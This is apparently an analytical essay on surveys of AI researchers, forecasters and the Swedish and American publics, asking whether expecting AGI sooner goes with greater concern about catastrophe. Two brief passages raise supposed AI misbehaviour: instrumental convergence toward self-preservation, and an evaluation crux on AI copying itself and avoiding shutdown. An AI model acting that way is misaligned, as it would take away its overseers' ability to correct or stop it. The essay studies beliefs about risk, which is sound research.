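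Such a statement can correlate with both expected AGI dates and worry even when those two are unrelated. Suppose that half of experts expect AGI late, half are unworried, and the two traits are independent. A quarter of experts then expect AGI late and are also unworried. If only this quarter agrees with the statement, agreement has a correlation of −0.58 with worry and 0.58 with expecting AGI late. Someone who saw only these correlations could easily conclude that expecting AGI late makes people calm. The same problem affects the statement's correlation with another item in Field's survey, that catastrophic risks from AI "are generally overstated", because both items partly measure how concerned someone is.

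Agreement that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" is a better indirect measure of timelines, because people who think today's machine learning methods are enough will tend to expect AGI sooner, and the statement doesn't mention worry. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on it, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. They also agreed much less that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Across the three groups, more confidence in current methods goes with more concern. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Like the forecasters Epoch AI described, they could have acquired both views together.

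Field's "timelines" record when respondents think people *should* build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner and to think the risks are overstated. This is unsurprising, since people who think a technology is safe have less reason to delay it, but it isn't evidence about whether people who expect AGI soon are worried.

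The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The link between familiarity and concern agrees with the AI Impacts finding about researchers who had thought more about AI risk. Again, the worry could have come before or after the reading.

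### Two dates for nearly the same milestone

A stated date is a good measure of a person's timeline only if they have a fairly definite date in mind, and the AI Impacts surveys give strong reason to doubt that most researchers do. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 randomly chosen respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every *occupation*. It told both groups to ignore whether employers would adopt the machines. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

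This 69-year gap makes little sense if respondents took the definitions literally. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job, and the second milestone should come at about the same time as the first, or earlier. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

The two questions differed in other ways. AI Impacts told the people asked about tasks, but not those asked about occupations, to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It took the occupations group through specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They may well have given a later date for automating all occupations because they had just thought of the hardest one. The January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors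 on the Future of AI* adds two possibilities that came up when AI Impacts tested its questions. Some people may have thought of physical work when considering occupations but not tasks, and some may have answered about adoption despite instructions not to.

AI Impacts also estimated a date in a third way, by asking respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, and extrapolating. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct question about tasks and 93 years for the one about occupations. A researcher who seems to have a short timeline might have given a date well after 2100 if asked a different question.

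The 2022 and 2023 results are still comparable despite the gap between the tasks and occupations wordings, because AI Impacts used the same wordings both times. The date for full automation of labor also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The gap would not weaken a correlation with risk if the occupations wording simply added 69 years to everyone's date, since the correlation among people who received that wording would be unchanged. The correlation weakens when people interpret the same wording differently. One respondent might notice that tasks and occupations amount to the same thing, another might picture robot surgeons, and a third might think of trade unions and regulators. Their dates would then differ even if they agreed about how fast AI will advance.

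### How noise shrinks a correlation

Differences of this sort act as noise, and there is a standard formula for how much noise weakens a correlation. The reliability of a measure is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that reflects real, stable differences between them. If the reliability of stated dates is 0.5, then half of the variation comes from things like a passing mood or an odd reading of the question. The formula is:

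observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of dates × reliability of risk estimates)

A correlation measures how far two quantities vary together, relative to how much each varies by itself. Random noise in the answers shrinks the correlation because it spreads out the dates and risk estimates without making them vary together any more. If the true correlation is −0.40 and the reliabilities are 0.5 for dates and 0.7 for risk estimates, the observed correlation will be about −0.40 × √0.35, or −0.24, so a moderate link would look weak. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be about −0.15.

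Nobody knows the real reliabilities. To estimate them, AI Impacts would have to ask the same people the same questions twice, a few weeks apart. The 0.7 figure is similar to what Ferrer and colleagues found when they repeated questions about the likelihood of illness after two weeks, but people know much more about illnesses such as strep throat than about superintelligence. The 0.5 figure for dates is a guess, but a plausible one, because the dates people give can shift by decades when the wording of the question changes.

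Risk estimates have problems too. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Of those asked about the chance that future AI advances would cause it, 47% gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. Of those asked about the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause it, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The difference between 47% and 51% could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that respondents gave the narrower event a lower probability. The third question added a 100-year deadline to the first, and the share giving at least 10% was only slightly lower, at 41%.

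Dividing an observed correlation by the same factor gives an estimate of the true correlation. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the Summit's −0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.42. This correction also widens the confidence interval in the same proportion, so a correlation that might be zero before the correction might still be zero afterwards.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two answers are independent. A respondent who has just read an alarming article might give both an earlier date and a higher risk estimate than they would have the day before. Such linked errors create a negative correlation between date and risk estimate even if people's settled views on the two subjects are unrelated. So noise could have hidden a link among AI researchers, but a weak measured correlation doesn't necessarily mean the true one is stronger.

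### Researchers' expectations in 2026

The 2047 estimate is now out of date. The researchers were surveyed less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and even they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still quoted 2047 as the researchers' median in April 2026 because there was no newer survey with the same questions.

The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that many people close to the technology expect rapid change. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though its range was 1.3 to 3 times.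 The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the report led many people to shorten their timelines. But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in companies and universities, found that they disagreed about the timing, the risks, and whether AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves at all.

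The evidence on how worried AI researchers are is mixed, partly because surveyors ask about different things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Tech Brew (2025), the survey took place in the summer of 2024, and 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. Grace criticises the survey's 4% response rate. But people can expect AI to do more good than harm and still take extinction seriously. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

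Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ too much for these figures to show a change in opinion, but it would be surprising if concern had fallen.

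So by late 2026, earlier dates and greater concern may both have become more common among researchers, unlike between 2022 and 2023. *Pacing the Frontier* combines the two, since it also warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to control it. But employees had little reason to sign if they expected automated research soon and weren't worried, or if they were worried but thought it was decades away. The signatures therefore can't show how often people hold one belief without the other.

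## Forecasters: similar dates and very different risks

Few AI researchers had thought much about when AGI would arrive before AI Impacts asked them, so a link between dates and risk may not show up in their answers. People who work on their forecasts for months should give more considered answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had been very accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and the rest on nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants refined their forecasts in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written reasoning. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the institute also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

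The table shows median answers. The first three rows come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the others come from a companion post on AI risk by Hadshar and the institute.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Chance that he says so by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
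| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Chance that it does so by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The other AGI question relied on the judgement of Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive counted as extinction.

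The experts expected AGI sooner, but not by enough to explain the gap in risk. If both groups thought AGI equally dangerous, and harm followed soon after it arrived, the experts' higher probability of AGI by 2100 would make their risk estimate about 1.2 times the superforecasters'. Their actual estimate was eight times as high. For 2050, the experts' probability of AGI was about twice the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction was about 37 times as high. The expert dates are uncertain because only nine AI experts answered the first question and only five answered the Bostrom question, while 29 estimated extinction risk.

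### Risk estimates that assume AGI by 2070

A follow-up survey gives a better test, because the institute asked 78 of the superforecasters and 23 of the AI experts to estimate the risk if AGI arrives. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and the experts 20%. Assuming that it did arrive by then, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the experts at 6%.

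Multiplying these medians gives 0.13% for the superforecasters and 1.2% for the experts, a ninefold gap. A factor of about 1.5 comes from the chance of AGI and a factor of six from the risk if AGI is developed, so most of the disagreement seems to be about how dangerous AGI would be. In the tournament, the people who later took the follow-up survey had given medians of 0.225% and 2%, also about a ninefold gap.

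Whether the groups differ more on AI's arrival or on its danger depends on the milestone, however. The institute also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined as a year in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 and the experts 15%, a factor of four. Their estimates of the risk if it arrived were 1% and 3%, a factor of three, so the groups differed slightly more on arrival than on danger. I would give the AGI version more weight in a forecast based on these data, because the chance of arrival multiplied by the conditional risk accounts for more than half of each group's overall risk for AGI, compared with less than a quarter for transformative AI.

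Both calculations are rough. Multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the products, and the follow-up questions were about extinction but didn't specify that AI had to cause it. "By 2070" also covers a fairly wide range of dates. An expert who pictured AGI in 2035 would be allowing 65 years for a catastrophe before 2100, while a superforecaster who pictured it in 2065 would be allowing 35.

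Superforecasters and experts disagree about the risk this century partly because they disagree about how long a catastrophe would take to follow AGI. When the institute moved the deadline for extinction to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3% and the experts' rose only to 7%. This narrowed the gap from sixfold to a little over twofold.

### The most worried forecasters on near-term questions

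Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. If worry made AI progress seem faster in general, these forecasters should also have expected unusually fast progress over the next few years. The finding is therefore some evidence against the idea that worry leads people to expect faster progress, at least for near-term dates.

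This evidence is weaker for distant dates. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. If so, worry could affect a forecast for 2060 without affecting one for 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Short-range accuracy therefore doesn't yet show which group to trust about extinction.

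### Eight weeks of debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

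The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
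| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI this century, but their final risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. The organisers had picked people with extreme views on risk, so if dates and risk were closely linked, the groups' dates should also have been far apart. They weren't on this measure, but it is imprecise, because someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 could both give a 90% chance of it arriving this century.

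The groups expected powerful AI at similar dates but disagreed greatly about what would happen afterwards. The median sceptic expected powerful AI before 2100 but didn't expect AI to displace humans until at least 350 years later. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the reason for this long delay as a question for further research.

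The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being, so the 30% is not the sceptics' estimate for extinction alone.

Many sceptics also thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were asked to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, they gave AI the largest share.

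### How much the near-term questions explained

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. Most had to have an answer by 2030. For each crux, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their risk estimate if it did. The organisers then worked out the estimate if it didn't. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it did. Their estimate if it didn't must be 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

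One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. No single near-term question explained more than roughly 5–10% of the disagreement. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities, the closest to questions about timelines, were not strong cruxes.

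These figures don't rule out a larger role for timing. The organisers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, and events before 2030 may be a poor guide to the following 70 years. Sceptics also can't consistently expect a large increase in their own estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't give more than a 10% chance to later raising it above 1%, because that alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%.

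Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. The organisers didn't report whether GPT-4 also led these participants to expect AGI sooner, but if it did, the same event moved their AGI dates earlier and lowered their risk estimates. Something similar may have happened among AI researchers between 2022 and 2023.

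Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader outlooks. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk was a highly informative question for both groups. People may be learning from colleagues they trust or simply following them. Either way, a shared social circle could shape both AGI dates and risk estimates.

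### Superforecasters' earlier dates in 2026

By spring 2026, superforecasters expected at least one AI milestone sooner than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

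Superforecasters and experts also gave similar dates for AGI. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The definition required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

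The groups with earlier dates for the software milestone were also more optimistic. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. But as with the AI researchers, group averages can't show whether individuals with earlier dates are more optimistic.

These results shouldn't be read as an update of the tournament. The 2026 experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, while the tournament's AI experts included people who specialise in existential risk. The definitions of AGI also differ, so the superforecasters' 2047 forecast can't be compared directly with their 2060 forecast for "advanced AI". The 2026 results don't include new extinction estimates, so they can't show whether the eightfold gap in risk remains.

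### A parallel from economics

Economists disagree about AI in a similar way. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The study covers growth, jobs and inequality but doesn't measure disagreement about extinction.

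Participants gave the probability of each scenario and forecast the economy under each one. The researchers then used a variance decomposition, a method that divides the total spread of possible outcomes into parts with different sources. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, the parts were:

| Source of the spread | Share |
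|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4% of it, and nearly all of that disagreement is about what capable AI would do to growth. The pattern was the same for employment, household income and wealth inequality.

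The economists disagreed about the pace of progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement had little effect on expected growth because the typical economist thought rapid progress would raise annual growth by only about one percentage point compared with the slower scenarios. Raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds about 0.13 points to expected growth. Within the moderate scenario, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts ran from 2.2% to 3.0%, a range about six times as large as that 0.13-point difference.

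Some of the disagreement about AI's effects may really be about how fast AI will progress. Each scenario combined research, software, robotics and other abilities, so two economists could have imagined different AI systems for the same scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because participants' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

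### Whom an early date should worry

Someone who thinks AGI is almost harmless has little reason to worry if it is near. How much a person worries about AGI arriving sooner depends on how dangerous they think it is, which statisticians call an interaction. The invented example below gives each person's risk estimate with no deadline and assumes that 50 more years of preparation would halve the risk.

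| | Expects AGI in 2030 | Expects AGI in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks AGI would be hard to control | 40% | 20% |
| Thinks AGI would be easy to control | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The earlier date adds 20 percentage points to the risk in the top row and 0.1 points in the bottom row. If each cell held 100 people, the correlation between arrival year and risk would be about −0.3, which is close to the −0.25 among AI safety leaders but would describe neither row well.

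The tournament's follow-up survey shows a similar pattern in real answers. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk from 0.225% to 1%, or about 0.8 percentage points, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, or four points. Proportionally, though, the superforecasters' estimate rose more. The interaction therefore depends on whether researchers measure risk in percentage points or in ratios, and in the invented example it disappears with ratios. Percentage points are usually the better guide to how much a change should worry people, because a tiny risk is still tiny after it doubles.

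An average across everyone could hide the interaction. If an experiment persuaded all 200 people in the right-hand column to expect AGI in 2030, and they adjusted their risk estimates to match the left-hand column, the average increase would be about 10 points, but half of them would have moved by 20 points and the other half by almost nothing.

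## Swedish adults: those who expect AGI sooner also expect loss of control sooner

AI safety leaders, AI researchers and forecasters have chosen to spend time thinking about AI or the future, and they may have picked up their beliefs about dates and risks from one another. A random sample of the public largely avoids these problems. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey that asked Swedish adults when they expect AGI and when they expect a loss of human control. The researchers, sociologists at Umeå University, invited 4,046 randomly chosen people to answer online and later sent a paper version to those who hadn't. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 people (25%) responded. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so some selection probably remains.

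Respondents said whether AI will lead to each of six developments. Those who expected a development then chose when it would happen, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years". The researchers described AGI as computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans, and loss of control as superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control.

| Development | Expect it at all | Within 10 years | Later |
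|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical advances | 82.6% | 57.3% | 25.3% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% | 13.1% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% | 10.9% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% | 24.5% |
| AI that does all jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% | 15.2% |

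Most respondents didn't expect AGI at all. Of those who did, nearly half expected it within ten years and about a fifth chose "more than 20 years". The paper's abstract is therefore misleading when it says that respondents projected AGI "beyond 20 years".

### Why more people expected loss of control than AGI

It seems odd that 34% of respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence when only 28% expected AI to match humans at every job. At least about 50 people must have expected the first but not the second, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

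These answers don't have to contradict each other. A machine might be able to outwit every government and still be bad at nursing or repairing roofs. Many Swedes seem to find it hard to imagine AI doing their own work. SOM-institutet's *Svensk AI-opinion 2023–2025* (2026), based on large random-sample surveys from the University of Gothenburg, found that 85% of respondents in 2025 thought that people, not robots or AI, would mainly do jobs like theirs over the next ten years. The figure was 96% among people who work in education and 93% in health care. The Umeå question had no time limit, but someone who doesn't expect AI to take over teaching within ten years may well doubt that it will ever do *all* jobs.

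The wording may also have made people more sceptical about AGI. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question resembles the one about occupations in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents to that survey gave much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

Another possibility is that some respondents used the superintelligence question to express general unease about AI. Someone who dislikes where the technology is going might agree that it will get out of control without having thought about what capabilities that would require. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

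### What the correlation of 0.70 measures

Among people who expected both AGI and loss of control, those who expected AGI sooner also tended to expect loss of control sooner. The correlation between the two dates was 0.70, which is strong and probably not a fluke. The paper doesn't give the number of people who expected both, but it can't be more than about 266. If it was 150, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.61 to 0.77.

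This correlation is much stronger than the −0.25 among AI safety leaders, but the two aren't directly comparable. The −0.25 relates a date to a probability of catastrophe, while this figure relates two dates and so doesn't measure how dangerous people think AGI is. Suppose one person expects AGI in 4 years and loss of control in 9, and another expects AGI in 14 years and loss of control in 19. Both are certain that people will lose control, and both expect it five years after AGI. If everyone reasoned like this, the correlation between the exact dates would be 1, even though nobody thought early AGI was more dangerous than late AGI.

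The survey suggests that, among people who expect both AGI and loss of control, those who expect AGI sooner also tend to expect loss of control sooner. The larger question is whether people who expect AGI sooner are also more likely to expect loss of control at all, and answering it requires including the people who answered "will not."

### The people who answered "never"

The researchers label these answers "never". They make up 72% of answers about AGI and 66% of answers about superintelligence. The people who gave them have no date to include in the correlation, so it leaves out everyone who expects AGI but thinks humans will stay in control.

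The dates people gave for AGI and for loss of control could have a correlation of 0.70 whether those who expect AGI sooner are more or less concerned about losing control. About 123 respondents expected AGI within ten years and about 143 expected it later. Suppose that 150 of these 266 people also expected loss of control. If 90 were from the early group (73% of it) and 60 from the late group (42%), the early group would be more concerned. If 60 were from the early group (49%) and 90 from the late group (63%), the early group would be less concerned. Fors Connolly and colleagues could use the answers they already have to find out which case is closer to the truth.

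Surveys of experts have had a milder version of this problem. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do most human professions. Respondents could tick "never" instead, but the averages excluded those answers. This hardly mattered for the 50% chance, where only 4% ticked "never", but 16.5% did for the 90% chance. Both shares are well below that in the Swedish survey, where "never" is the median answer about AGI.

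Treating "never" as a very late date wouldn't solve the problem, because about 70% of respondents would then have the same value on each question. The correlation would mostly show whether people who expect AGI also expect loss of control. It is better to report separately whether people with different AGI dates are more or less likely to expect loss of control, and how the dates compare among those who expect both.

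"Never" also overstates some of these answers. Someone who sees a 30% chance of losing control of AI, which is a very high risk estimate, should still choose "will not" because that outcome is more likely. Questions about what *could* happen get more agreement. In a Norwegian survey from March 2025, about half of respondents thought AI could become an existential threat (Slettemeås, 2025, *På vei mot et superintelligent, syntetisk og robotstøttet hverdagsliv?*). Nearly seven in ten thought the race between great powers could contribute to AI getting out of control. Norwegians may differ from Swedes, but the wording probably accounts for much of the higher agreement.

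### Some people give early dates for everything

The correlation of 0.70 between the dates for AGI and loss of control arises partly because respondents who gave early dates for one development tended to give early dates for all the others. The correlation is positive for all 15 pairs of the six developments, and the 14 pairs other than AGI and loss of control have an average correlation of about 0.48.

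Respondents who expect AGI or loss of control sooner also tend to expect much better living standards sooner (correlations of 0.57 and 0.53, respectively). Some may believe that technology changes the world quickly. Others may have chosen the same period each time, since all six questions offered the same six periods.

Expected AGI dates correlated at least as strongly with the dates people gave for benefits as with those for unemployment (0.41) and damage to democracy (0.44). If people expected AGI soon mainly because AI frightened them, their AGI dates would probably correlate more strongly with the dates for harms than with those for benefits. This is evidence against reverse causation, but it is weak because the survey didn't measure fear and each correlation comes from a different set of people.

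A partial correlation estimates how much of the link between two quantities remains after removing what each shares with a third. Here the third is the living-standards date, which stands in for the general tendency to give early or late dates. Let *a* be the correlation between the AGI and loss-of-control dates (0.701), *b* the correlation between the AGI and living-standards dates (0.567), and *c* the correlation between the loss-of-control and living-standards dates (0.525). Then:

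partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

The product b × c, about 0.30, is the correlation we would expect between the AGI and loss-of-control dates if they were related only through the living-standards date. Subtracting it from 0.701 leaves 0.403. The denominator, about 0.70, adjusts for the variation removed from both dates. The result is 0.403 / 0.70, or about 0.58.

This figure is an approximate calculation from the paper's published table of correlations; the researchers do not report it. Adjusting for the expected dates of all four other developments in the same way leaves a correlation of about 0.52. The link between AGI and loss of control still seems fairly strong, but there are several reasons not to take either number too literally.

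The formula assumes that all three correlations come from the same people, but each comes from a different group of respondents. The 0.57 comes from people who expected AGI and better living standards, while the 0.53 comes from people who expected better living standards and loss of control. Only respondents who expected all three events belong to every group, and there may not be many of them.

The living-standards date is also a noisy measure of the general tendency. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020) used simulations in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* to show that adjusting for a poorly measured variable removes too little of its influence. They quote a formula from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that allows for this. The formula implies that the partial correlation would fall from 0.58 to about 0.48 if the living-standards date had a reliability of 0.7, and to about 0.26 if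 the reliability were 0.5. Noise in the other two dates would usually have the opposite effect and hide part of the link.

The calculation may also remove too much. Someone who expects AGI in ten years might expect living standards to rise soon after *because* of AGI. In that case, removing the living-standards date would also remove some of their real belief about AGI. I think 0.70 overstates the specific link between AGI and loss of control, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

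### Optimists, ambivalents and sceptics

Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents by the developments they expected, using latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of answers. They left out the AGI question because AGI isn't clearly good or bad. The table gives the estimated chance that a member of each group expected each development.

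| | Optimists (47%) | Ambivalents (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advances | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Higher unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Damage to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 11% | 65% | – |

Most people who expected loss of control were ambivalents, and most ambivalents also expected major medical advances. Ambivalents expect AI to be powerful, while sceptics expect little from it, good or bad. "Never" answers need careful interpretation because optimists and sceptics can both reject loss of control for very different reasons.

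The paper doesn't compare the groups' AGI dates, though doing so could help show whether people who expect AGI sooner are more concerned. If ambivalents who expect AGI gave earlier dates than optimists who expect AGI, that would be better evidence than the 0.70.

Education was the strongest predictor of group membership. The odds of being an optimist rather than an ambivalent were 1.7 times as high for people with higher education as for people with less education. SOM-institutet found a similar difference in 2025, when 63% of the least educated and 51% of the most educated agreed at least partly that AI is a threat to humanity. But education had almost no relationship with the dates people gave in the Umeå survey. It seems to affect whether people expect bad outcomes but not when they expect AGI, so it is unlikely to be a common cause of both.

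Age and self-rated knowledge of AI were only weakly correlated with the dates. Older respondents expected loss of control somewhat sooner (a correlation of −0.19), and people who rated their knowledge highly expected it slightly later (0.14). Older people also rated their knowledge lower, and controlling for age with the same formula reduces the knowledge correlation to about 0.09. Neither can explain why the AGI and loss-of-control dates are correlated, because controlling for age leaves that correlation at 0.70 and knowledge had almost no link with the AGI date. The researchers didn't ask how closely people follow AI news or whom they discuss it with, so these could still influence both dates.

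### Expecting an event without measuring worry

The Umeå survey measured which events people expect and when, not how worried they are. Other Swedish surveys have asked about worry, though not about AGI dates. *AI blir vardag* (Weissenbilder, Wessman and Bergström, 2026) reports that 88% of Swedes in 2025 found it very or fairly worrying that false information made with AI could affect elections. In the Umeå survey a year earlier, 39% expected AI to cause a very large deterioration of democracy. The questions describe different harms, but a person can worry about AI in elections without expecting it to do lasting damage to democracy.

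SOM-institutet asks a question closer to extinction, which is whether AI is a threat to humanity. In 2024, 57% of respondents agreed at least partly that it is, compared with the 34% in the Umeå survey who expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The share was 54% in 2025, but only 13% called the statement completely correct. In Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), a March survey of 2,013 people, respondents also expected AI to make almost every social problem worse within five years, with health care among the few exceptions. To link these concerns to timelines, researchers would have to ask the same people about both, as some American pollsters have done.

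## The American public: short timelines and widespread concern

On 14 April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults online. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), Elsey and Moss estimate that 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people, but that only 28% worried at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. They estimate that 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

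### What went with worry in 2023

Elsey and Moss used a regression to estimate how people's worry varies with each of their other answers about AI when the rest stay fixed, controlling for age, sex, race, region, education, income and political party. Worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good, followed by thinking extinction likely within fifty years, and then by expecting AI to surpass people. Elsey and Moss state this order in the text and show the sizes of the associations in charts.

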